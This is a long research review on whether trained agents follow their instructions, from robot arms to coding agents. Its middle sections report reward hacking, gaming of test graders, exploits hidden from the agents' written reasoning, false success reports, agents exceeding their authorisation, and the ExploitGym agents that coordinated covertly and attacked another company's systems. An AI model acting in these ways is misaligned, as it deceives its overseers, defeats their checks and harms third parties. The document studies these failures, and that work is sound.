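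Shi, Chen and colleagues tested a combination of imitation and reward training on a real robot. In one task, the robot had to choose among three cubes of different colours and push the one named in the instruction. The policies first imitated a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. They then received reward training in simulation while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations, which keeps them from forgetting how the real scene looks. The table gives success rates in per cent for this task and for opening a drawer, which requires no choice.

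| Training | OpenVLA, named cube | OpenVLA, drawer | π0.5, named cube | π0.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, real demonstrations | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, real and simulated | 51.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| With reward training added | 68.3 | 35.0 | 18.3 | 65.0 |

An arm that chose a cube at random and always pushed it successfully would succeed a third of the time. OpenVLA did clearly better than that after imitating both kinds of demonstration, so imitation was enough to make it use the colour words. The image in these demonstrations didn't show which cube to push, so a policy could match them only by using the instruction. Reward training then added 17 points on the cubes and 35 on the drawer for OpenVLA, and 8 and 55 for π0.5. Both models gained more on the drawer task, which required skill but no choice.

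The low scores for π0.5 on the cubes are hard to interpret because pushing the wrong cube and failing to make proper contact with the right one both counted as failures. The low scores could therefore come from poor pushing or from not following the colour named in the instruction. The researchers tested one trained policy per condition, in 60 trials with the cubes and 20 with the drawer.

### Language models

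Developers of language models face the same choice. In supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation training, a model learns to reproduce answers that people have supplied or approved, one token at a time. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, turned those same answers into a reward. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate network converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity

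$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert},$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the answer in the dataset and $E$ gives the embedding. The model can earn a high reward with different words as long as the meaning is close. Both methods learn from the same answers, so this comparison separates the training method from the target better than most.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. On this test, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B won 21.0 per cent of comparisons after imitation training and 26.3 per cent after reward training. Imitation followed by reward training reached 30.7 per cent, so the combination did best, as it had with the robots.

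These figures don't establish that the model followed its instructions more closely, because a judge may prefer an answer for being clearer or fuller. The reward also compares answers only with each other, not with the instruction. If a user asks for three reasons and the model gives five, its answer may still be very close in meaning to one that gave three, and so lose little reward.

Wang and colleagues also used different software for imitation and reward training, and the learning rate for imitation was ten times higher than for reward training on the Qwen models and thirty times higher on Llama-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-8B scored 33.0 per cent before training, 23.1 after imitating one of the two datasets and 32.7 after reward training on it. This suggests that imitation can damage abilities that reward training preserves, but the higher learning rate may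 have caused some of the damage.

Reward training for reasoning typically checks much less of an answer than imitation training does. Wang and colleagues describe rewards that depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Suppose a user asks for a solution in one paragraph without algebra. If the reward checks only the final number, a correct answer with two pages of algebra gets the full reward, and training does nothing to maintain the model's habit of following instructions about length and style. If long working makes correct answers more likely, training will weaken that habit. A reward that also checked the length and the absence of algebra would strengthen it, even with the same algorithm. A program can check a word limit exactly, but checking whether an answer follows the instruction "explain it to a child" requires a judge that may make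 mistakes.

### Training method or matching reward

The training method alone does not decide whether an agent follows its instructions, because policies trained the same way can behave differently. OpenVLA, trained only by imitation, took the requested object in about 80 per cent of Liu and colleagues' trials with two familiar objects. OpenVLA-OFT, also trained by imitation, almost never did a newly named task in familiar LIBERO scenes. The tests differ in several ways, and a random choice would succeed more often between two objects than among many. But differences in the data would also produce this result. Liu and colleagues varied the object, its position and the table independently, so no position was tied to a particular object, whereas each LIBERO scene keeps its objects in nearly fixed places. In MiniRTS, more variety in the game reduced errors in unit names by a third, even though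 the algorithm stayed the same.

Changing the training method while keeping the data similar has had less effect on which object an arm chooses than changing the data has. In Liu and colleagues' test with familiar objects, it had almost no effect. Kondoh and colleagues' results with π0.5 offer limited support for this pattern, because the mismatched pairs helped more with changed tasks than reward training alone did. The method has a much larger effect on whether the arm completes the action it begins.

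The evidence therefore suggests that faithfulness depends on how well the reward, data and instruction match, while the training method explains much of the difference in success. Reward training still makes that match easier to achieve in practice. Liu and colleagues could have put a second object in every training scene without recording new demonstrations, because their simulator already had a record of which object the instruction named. Developers who use imitation would need a person or a planner to demonstrate both choices. Reward training loses this advantage when no program can check whether the agent followed the instruction, as with "put the bowl away carefully".

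A higher success rate can also make instructions more useful for predicting what an agent will do without making the agent more faithful to them. In trials with two familiar objects, predicting that the requested object would end up on the plate would have been right 61.5 per cent of the time after imitation training and 75 per cent after reward training. Predictions of only which object the arm would grasp would have improved by less than 3 points. Separating these effects would require an experiment that trains the same starting policy by each method, in scenes with one object and in scenes with several, and records the first object the arm touches. If having to match the instruction to an object is what matters, training with several objects instead of one should improve that first choice under both methods, and by more than switching from imitation to rewards.

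## Reports on language-model agents that departed from their task

When a robot arm takes the wrong object, it may have failed to connect a word to the object it names. A large language model asked to repair a program can usually restate its instructions and answer questions about them, even when they run to several paragraphs. If it then does something else, misunderstanding the words is probably not the cause.

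Developers train these models partly by rewarding them on similar tasks. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, a training environment typically contains a snapshot of a software project, a description of a fault and a set of hidden tests. The agent earns its reward if its version passes the tests. "Fix the fault" and "make the tests pass" require the same work as long as only a real fix can pass. If the tests have a gap, an agent can pass them without fixing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking.

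### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

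METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts such runs.

| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
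|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, cheats three times and fails honestly three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluators discard the cheating runs and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore too long for the model to complete at least half the time under the first rule, but not under the other two.

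The success rate measures how often the model does the task within the rules if cheating counts as failure, and how often the grader reports a pass if cheating counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating would estimate how well the model does when it works honestly, but only if those runs were otherwise like the rest, and Gui's records of other models suggest they aren't. Those models typically began with an honest attempt and looked for the answer when that stalled. Discarding such runs removes many that were heading for failure, so the remaining success rate is too high. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

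An agent can pass a task without doing it, but a reader who sees the task's name and the word "passed" will naturally assume that it did the task. Treating Sol's passes that way multiplies its estimated horizon by more than 20. The name and the result may be enough to predict whether the grader will report another pass, but not how the agent will get there or whether anyone could use the program it produces.

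METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.

### Lenient and strict graders

METR could observe Sol's behaviour but did not control its training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. A lenient grader with three known weaknesses supplied the reward. A strict grader, which those weaknesses didn't affect, checked the results but had no influence on training. The researchers counted a submission $s$ as a confirmed exploit only if

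$$D(s) \neq \varnothing, \qquad E_{\text{lenient}}(s) = 1, \qquad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0,$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of known exploits that a detector finds in the code, and each $E$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The detector alone isn't enough, because the exploit may never run or the program may also be correct. A disagreement between the graders isn't enough either, because the strict one may reject a program for unrelated reasons. The researchers read 400 submissions that met all the conditions and confirmed every one as an exploit.

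The training reward was

$$R = 4\,E_{\text{lenient}}\,T + F,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response contains a complete block of written reasoning, and $F$ is a score between 0 and 1 for its format. A correct program and an exploit could both earn the maximum of 5. No term checked whether the model had obeyed the rules in its instructions.

In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the exploits and addressed them in one of five ways, from requesting them to prohibiting them. In all five cases, the lenient pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so nearly all the passes were exploits. Prohibiting the exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common, but didn't stop them. These small models could hardly solve the problems honestly, so exploits were almost the only way to pass. The experiment shows that reward training can override a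 clear prohibition, but it doesn't show how often commercial agents ignore one.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged each confirmed exploit. The table gives the percentage of exploits acknowledged.

| What the instructions did | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested exploits | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
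| Allowed them | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Described them without comment | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Prohibited them | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Prohibited them as a sign of a dangerous AI | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

In the remaining cases, the models' reasoning either left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate, even though the reward didn't favour concealment. The instructions asked for brief reasoning, which might explain some omissions, but the same models nearly always mentioned exploits when they had permission to use them.

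In another version, the models learned about the exploits from documents in earlier training, and the instructions didn't mention them. The two Qwen models omitted or disguised about 30 per cent of their exploits, while Llama and Gemma omitted or disguised nearly all of theirs, even though Gemma had been the most open model in the first version. An observer who checks an agent's written reasoning therefore can't assume that a model that disclosed its exploits under one set of instructions will disclose them under another.

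Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also tested whether a model had stopped understanding the prohibition. After training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B under the strongest prohibition, they gave it multiple-choice questions, such as whether a particular exploit would obey or violate an instruction not to reward hack. The model still identified the exploits as reward hacking. But when the researchers described the same act as something the model itself was considering, it often called the act a way to prevent cheating. Misreading the instruction is therefore a poor explanation of the model's behavior.

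Some models also adopted exploits without any reward training on this grader. The researchers gave agents without this training ten programs that the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had written for other problems, all of which had passed the lenient grader. Claude Opus 4.7 then used an exploit in 84.9 per cent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. Someone who read only the task would have missed the programs' influence on the agents' behaviour, as with Gopher, which copied the habit of asking questions from its worked examples.

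### Who counts, and what they count

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gives one of the few base rates for attempts to get a score without doing the intended work. Reviewers found such attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models, or 1.3 per cent. The highest rate for a single model was 5.3 per cent. Language models reviewed every run, and people checked every case included in the count. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

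Gui, by contrast, reports that nearly every model tested tried to recover an existing answer. The tasks came from three large software projects, and Gui had removed the answers and blocked the network. The two findings are compatible because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour and checked whether a model ever showed it over many runs, whereas *OWE-Bench* reports the share of runs in which it occurred. Gui also found that attempts were rare on easy problems.

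Counts of reward hacking can differ widely even for the same runs. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in working copies of business software, in 3,000 runs over 20 tasks. Four language models then judged the runs for reward hacking. Of the 2,272 runs that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 rated 15.0 per cent as at least suspicious, Claude Opus 5.5 rated 20.2 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 68.3 per cent. The share rated as clear exploits ranged from 0 to 3.2 per cent across the four judges.

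The judges seem to disagree mainly about when a run should count as suspicious. Opus 5.5 and Astra put only 51 per cent of the runs in the same category, but their suspicion scores ranked the runs in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85. Fu and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't show which judge is right. The comparison leaves out 728 runs, almost all because at least one judge refused to score them, and those runs may not be typical.

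Researchers also have to decide whether to count acts or outcomes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts changing the test files as reward hacking even if the agent's answer is correct. A count based on the submitted answer could leave out the same run. Counting outcomes makes sense for checking whether the program works, but acts are a better guide to what the agent will do next time.

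### Acting beyond the permission given

An agent can finish its task correctly and still do something that nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their permission. Each task specifies the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

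Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model, the amount of reasoning and the surrounding software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall: the rate was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task was based on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, or on a variation of one.

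Agents exceeded their permission in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of the other runs. Asking may have helped, because the simulated user refused any proposal outside the agent's permission. But the researchers didn't control whether agents asked, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

Sometimes the agent no longer has the user's original instruction. Software for long tasks may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator tells an agent to recommend action against abusive accounts but not to suspend them. The summary drops that restriction and keeps only the objective of containing the abuse. In other tasks of this kind, agents took the action that the missing sentence had ruled out. An observer with the original instruction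 would conclude that the agent had disobeyed, but the agent was acting on a different text, like the low-level policy in a hierarchical VLA.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) collects several cases that developers have published from their own testing and use. OpenAI reported that a preview of GPT-5.6 ran destructive cleanup on virtual machines that the user hadn't named, and marked an unverified equation as verified. Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from a record of changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, then added tests and monitoring before restoring access to a limited group.

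The largest case began in July 2026 with a security evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's agents, which ran in separate, restricted environments, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat throughout the evaluation, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

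### Preference, permission or error

The ExploitGym agents' persistence with the scorer suggests that training had given them a preference for scoring well. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to hide information or influence the evaluator. But deceiving the scorer does nothing to bring about what the instruction describes, so it helps complete the task only if completing it means getting the scorer's approval. In that case, the commenter is also describing a preference for scoring well.

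The experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues is the best evidence that reward training can produce such a preference, because the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded. Gui also attributes models' search for existing answers to reward training in environments that leaked answers. But Gui tested finished models and didn't compare versions trained with and without leaks, so this explanation is an interpretation.

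Another possibility is that the instruction didn't specify how to do the task. A request to fix a fault doesn't by itself forbid searching for an existing fix, and an employer might welcome that. According to Gui, the agents' general instructions assigned a role, encouraged step-by-step reasoning and tool use, and limited the agent to reading files. Gui mentions no ban on such searches. If this were the whole explanation, a clear prohibition would stop the behaviour, but it didn't in the experiment with the lenient grader. METR's definition of cheating also includes strategies that the task explicitly disallowed.

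Some departures that look deliberate are plain errors. In 448 failed runs in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting in a way the task did not permit. In 57 of those runs, it changed the right setting but moved it too far, which looks more like misjudgement than pursuit of another goal. Fu and colleagues also kept the instructions short and hid the grading checks, so some agents may not have known the limits.

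They also ran 17 trials of a modified task in which a fault returned about once a second, so no repair could last. The agents falsely reported success in 11 of them. Each false report followed a test that passed just before the fault returned, so the agents had evidence for what they wrote, but they relied on it too readily. *The Agent Knew* describes misreports that are harder to excuse, because they continued even when the researchers gave the agent an accurate record of its actions.

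Outsiders can rarely tell which of these explanations fits a particular incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should establish whether specific reward training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems.

Published incidents also can't show how common such behaviour is, because someone has to notice a case and decide to report it, and the reports seldom include the number of uneventful runs. A fall in reported cases wouldn't necessarily mean the behaviour had become rarer, either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected Sol's misconduct, and wrote that it might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, since they could have learned to evade detection.

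A controlled test could separate these explanations better than more incident reports. Experimenters could give an agent the same task with an exploitable grader and either say nothing about exploits, clearly prohibit them, or credibly state that they will earn nothing. An agent that had merely assumed it had permission should stop when exploits are prohibited. If the agent continues despite the prohibition but stops when exploits no longer pay, a preference for scoring well is the better explanation. Exploits that result from error should continue at about the same rate in all three conditions.

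## How people read behaviour when they know the instruction

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it does any part of understanding.

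McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary with the same title as McDermott's paper, explains that they describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. McDermott also ridiculed the idea that AI's problems would disappear if the parts of a program could talk to each other in ordinary language. Writing 33 years later, Ireson-Paine suspected that far fewer people still believed this. Part of the idea has since returned in agents whose high-level policy writes sentences for a low-level one, and semantic drift is one way this communication can fail.

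An instruction can act as a wishful mnemonic for a whole agent. Someone who writes "Put the bowl in the drawer" is expressing a wish, and an observer who watches the arm and says "it's putting the bowl in the drawer" has turned that wish into a description. In McDermott's case, a programmer can rename "UNDERSTAND" throughout a program without changing how it runs. An instruction, however, is an input that can change what the policy does, and it describes the agent only to the extent that it does so. In the swap tests where π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual object, the instruction had little influence on the choice.

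Mitchell extends the warning to the tests that researchers use. Datasets with names like "Reading Comprehension" tested only a narrow version of that skill, but when machines beat human scores on them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. People can misread robot benchmarks in the same way. A high score on LIBERO's Object suite doesn't show that a policy follows instructions, because the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions did just as well.

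Mitchell also thinks such language can influence how experts think about their own systems. But she and McDermott argue from examples, and neither measured how often or how much names mislead people.

### Judging a specification on paper

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a closely related idea, the common belief that people can check an autonomous system by reading a formal specification of what it must do. Their specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for constraints on events over time, such as reaching a flag within 20 steps and avoiding certain squares until then.

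The 62 participants judged robot teams playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to take a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases. Each case had a starting layout and a specification, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose. Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They had practised with feedback beforehand, and they earned more money for more correct answers.

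Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33 per cent. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, better than the average participant.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as decision trees, and as indented English text that spelled out every symbol. Participants tended to prefer the English, and several said it was more like natural language. Yet the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The results can't rule out a small benefit, but preferring the English version didn't mean that participants understood it better. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and verify systems, tended to score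 higher, though the correlation was only 0.28.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid whether or not they were. When a specification was valid, they were right more often than wrong, with an effect size $d$ of 0.82. (This is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.) When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, with a larger effect ($d = -1.12$). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader of "put the bowl in the drawer" could easily do the same, picturing a careful way to move the bowl and stopping before considering that the instruction also permits ways that chip it.

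Participants' confidence was of little use for spotting these errors. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the effect size was only 0.09. If average confidence for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen average for right answers would exceed one for wrong answers about 52.5 per cent of the time. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so double-checking only the judgements they felt unsure about would have missed many of their mistakes.

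Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. They found 25, of which three cited relevant research from the social sciences and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. In 2019, Jiang, Gu and colleagues and the Facebook AI researchers made similarly untested claims in the neighbouring field of agents that act on written instructions.

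Among the earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues review, one by Vinter and colleagues comes closest to McDermott's worry. Computer scientists trained in a specification language didn't always reason logically about its statements. When a specification referred to real-world things, they fell back on informal reasoning about those things. Familiar words can thus lead even readers who know the formal rules to make assumptions that the formula doesn't contain.

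This is indirect evidence about instructed agents, because participants judged specifications and never watched a trained agent. The robots would satisfy their specification by definition, so participants didn't have to wonder whether a policy was using it, which made the task easier than reading an instruction. But checking every possible plan against nested time limits is much harder than understanding a request about a bowl. The English text was also a line-by-line translation of logic, not something a person would naturally say. The 45 per cent figure therefore doesn't carry over to robot instructions, and Siu and colleagues don't apply it to real-world robot validation either. The tendency to approve and the weak link between confidence and accuracy are more likely to carry over, because they resemble biases psychologists have found in other kinds of reasoning.

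### Watching an agent learn

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, did show people trained agents. They began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some background in reinforcement learning. The participants watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake, a grid of safe squares and holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers divided the interviews into 264 statements and found four recurring themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Goals accounted for 23 statements.

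Some of these goals went beyond the reward. For example, observers said the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing about safety. Hilpert and colleagues present this as people projecting their own idea of the task onto the agent. But "safely" still predicts most of what the agent does. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent that pursues only the exit must also avoid holes. The prediction would fail if the grid also contained something that damaged the agent without ending the attempt, because the agent would not have learned to avoid it. The videos showed no such case, so observers had no evidence against their description.

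The second study recruited 34 participants online and used two tasks. In one, the researchers redrew the frozen lake as a room, replacing the elf with a cleaning robot and the holes with vases, and adding two patches of dirt that earned extra reward. In the other, a robot arm pushed a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. Participants watched six videos, one from each of the early, middle and late stages of learning in each task. After each video they answered an open question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 responses. The researchers divided these into 1,105 statements.

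Before each task, Hilpert and colleagues told participants what the agent's objectives were and how its environment gave rewards. Most of the participants' statements about goals stayed close to this briefing. Of these statements, 276 were about outcomes, such as cleaning up the dirt or moving the box to the target. Another 55 were about how the task was done, including speed, efficiency, accuracy and safety. Participants said only four times that the agent had no goal, but they had been asked what goals the robot had, which discourages that answer.

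One participant wrote that the arm wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Another said the goal was to help elderly people with duties they couldn't manage alone. The patient existed only in the story, and the actual task was a modified version of a standard simulation in which an arm pushes a box to a target, with a reward for bringing the box closer and a large bonus for delivery. Hilpert and colleagues had replaced the elf partly so that people would be less inclined to treat the agent as human. Calling the box "medication" may have undermined that aim, much as McDermott would have expected.

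Participants also estimated, as a percentage, how much of its task each agent had learned. Their estimates rose steadily from the early videos to the late ones and, according to Hilpert and colleagues, closely followed the agents' actual progress as measured by cumulative reward. At first participants rated the cleaning robot as further along than the robot arm, but later they rated the arm as further along. The paper compares perceived and actual progress in a graph but doesn't give a number for the gap.

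People can therefore judge roughly how well an agent is doing at a task while crediting it with goals it was never rewarded for. The study also can't show how much the briefing helped, because every participant received it. Separating what people saw from what they had read would have required a group that watched the same videos without knowing the objective.

Misreading an agent's goals can also affect how people treat it. Hilpert and colleagues describe experiments by Ho and others in which people taught an agent by giving it rewards. The teachers used rewards to communicate, as if the agent could work out what they meant, and kept doing so even when this hindered the agent's learning.

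### The same movement under different goals

To find out how a stated goal affects an observer, an experimenter has to change the goal and keep the behaviour the same. Psychologists did this with human actors in *One Step Ahead*. Participants told an actor to "take it" or "leave it", then saw the actor's hand start to move towards an object or away from it. The hand vanished in mid-movement, and participants judged where they had last seen it. Their judgements were closer to the object after "take it" than after "leave it".

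*Affordance Matching Predictively Shapes the Perceptual Representation of Others' Ongoing Actions* summarises similar experiments in which the actor announced the goal himself, then reached or withdrew regardless of what he had said. His statement didn't predict his movement, but it still shifted where people thought they had seen his hand. A simple association with direction is an unlikely cause, because in further tests in *One Step Ahead*, pushing a joystick forwards or backwards instead of speaking didn't account for the effect.

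People also seem to perceive movements as more sensible than they are. In *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, participants saw a hand reach straight towards an obstacle and reported the hand as higher than when the same path was clear, as if it had begun to go over the obstacle. If this extends to robots, an observer who knows that someone asked for the plate may see an arm as nearer to the plate than it is, and on a better path to it. However, participants in these experiments watched a hand rather than a robot arm, and they reported what they saw in a brief glimpse, not which of several objects they thought an agent was after.

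*One Step Ahead* interprets the shift as a sensible way to combine expectation with imperfect vision, and simple algebra shows when such a combination pays off. Let $x$ be the position an observer's eyes report, $g$ the position the stated goal suggests, and $w$ the weight the observer gives to the goal. The observer's judgement is

$$\hat x = (1-w)\,x + w\,g.$$

Suppose that vision alone is right on average but has a typical error of $\sigma$, and that $g$ is a distance $\Delta$ from the true position. The average squared error of the judgement is then $(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\Delta^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for vision alone. Knowing the goal reduces the error if

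$$\Delta < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2-w}{w}}.$$

With a typical visual error of 2 centimetres and a weight of 0.2, the stated goal helps if it is off by less than 6 centimetres. With a weight of 0.5, the limit falls to about 3.5 centimetres, so an observer who gives the instruction more weight needs it to be more accurate. A poor view increases $\sigma$ and raises the limit, so even a rough statement of the goal can help someone who can barely see the arm.

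Expectations don't always distort what people report. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, raters scored fish reflexes from video clips that stated how long each fish had been out of the water. Some clips appeared twice, once with the true time and once with a false one. Raters who had said beforehand that time out of water would affect the reflexes gave 3,525 scores, which showed no bias from the false information.

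*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* gives a possible reason for the difference. Observers are most prone to bias when they have a stake in the result, when what they are observing is hard to see or loosely defined, and when judging it is subjective. It is usually easy to see which object a gripper closed on, so knowing the instruction probably has little effect on that judgement. It is much harder to tell what the arm was trying to do when it closed on empty air. Developers who want their robot to have understood the request also have a stake in the answer, and they often write the explanations that other people read.

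A false label can change behaviour as well as how people perceive it, which makes some well-known experiments harder to apply here. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes a 1960s study in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues gave students randomly assigned rats to train. They told some students that their rats came from bright stock and others that theirs were dull. The supposedly bright rats performed better, but their students may have handled and trained them more patiently. Someone who believes that a robot understands requests might likewise lay out the objects more neatly for it, so a fair test of observers should use recordings.

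### When knowing the goal improves predictions

There is a good case for telling people a robot's goal, because its behaviour can be weak evidence of that goal. According to *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), a robot's behaviour in any situation follows directly from the objective it optimises, but a user who has seen only a few uninformative movements will struggle to work out that objective, and so to anticipate the robot in harder situations. People also may not be able to tell a perfect path for one objective from a slightly imperfect path for another. A correct statement of the goal would save them a great deal of guessing.

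The argument assumes that the robot optimises a known objective. In that paper, the objective is a weighted sum of features, and the aim is to teach people the weights. An instruction doesn't specify the weights, because people leave many of their preferences unsaid, and it describes a trained policy's goal only if the policy has learned to act on the instruction. But that condition often holds, or holds well enough. In a familiar scene, an instructed robot usually does what it is told, for whatever reason, so a person who predicts that it will is usually right.

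The usefulness of the instruction therefore depends on how often the robot gets unfamiliar requests. A rough calculation for a policy like π0.5 illustrates this. In familiar scenes, the arm takes the named object 98 per cent of the time. When someone asks for something unusual in a familiar scene, as in the swap tests of Jiang, Cao and colleagues, it takes the named object 13 per cent of the time and the scene's usual object 86.5 per cent. One observer always predicts the named object, with 95 per cent confidence. A second, more experienced observer ignores the instruction and predicts the object the robot usually takes in that scene. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each.

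| Share of unusual requests | Reader who trusts the instruction | Reader's overconfidence (points) | Observer who knows the robot's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | −3.0 | 98.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 5.5 | 96.9 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 39.5 | 92.3 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |

Someone with no idea which of six objects the robot will take would be right 17 per cent of the time. A reader who trusts the instruction does far better, unless almost every request is unusual. The opposing view is right about newcomers, even when the policy hardly uses language. But a reader who trusts the instruction never does better than someone who has learned the robot's habits by watching it. That reader is also badly overconfident when requests are varied.

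If a policy instead follows words, taking the named object 90 per cent of the time even for unusual requests, the reader is right at least 90 per cent of the time in every row of the table, so the same 95 per cent confidence is nearly justified throughout. The observer who relies on habit does worse as unusual requests become more common.

Knowing the instruction should mostly improve a reader's accuracy when the policy has passed swap tests in similar scenes, or when the arm hasn't yet moved and the reader has no other evidence. It should mostly inflate the reader's confidence when requests are unusual for their scenes and the policy relies on shortcuts. Feedback could limit this overconfidence, but only if it comes from unusual requests. A user who sees the robot succeed at its normal tasks every day is right to grow more confident about those tasks, but may carry that confidence over to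 new ones.

### The missing experiment

No experiment found so far keeps an instructed agent's behaviour fixed while varying the instruction that observers read. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) is the closest study on robots like those in this field. Its online participants read a task description, saw an image of the task and some information about the robot's performance, then rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed and how surprised they would be if it failed. These ratings concern only success, and a person can correctly expect a robot to fail at fetching the plate without knowing that it will bring the bowl instead.

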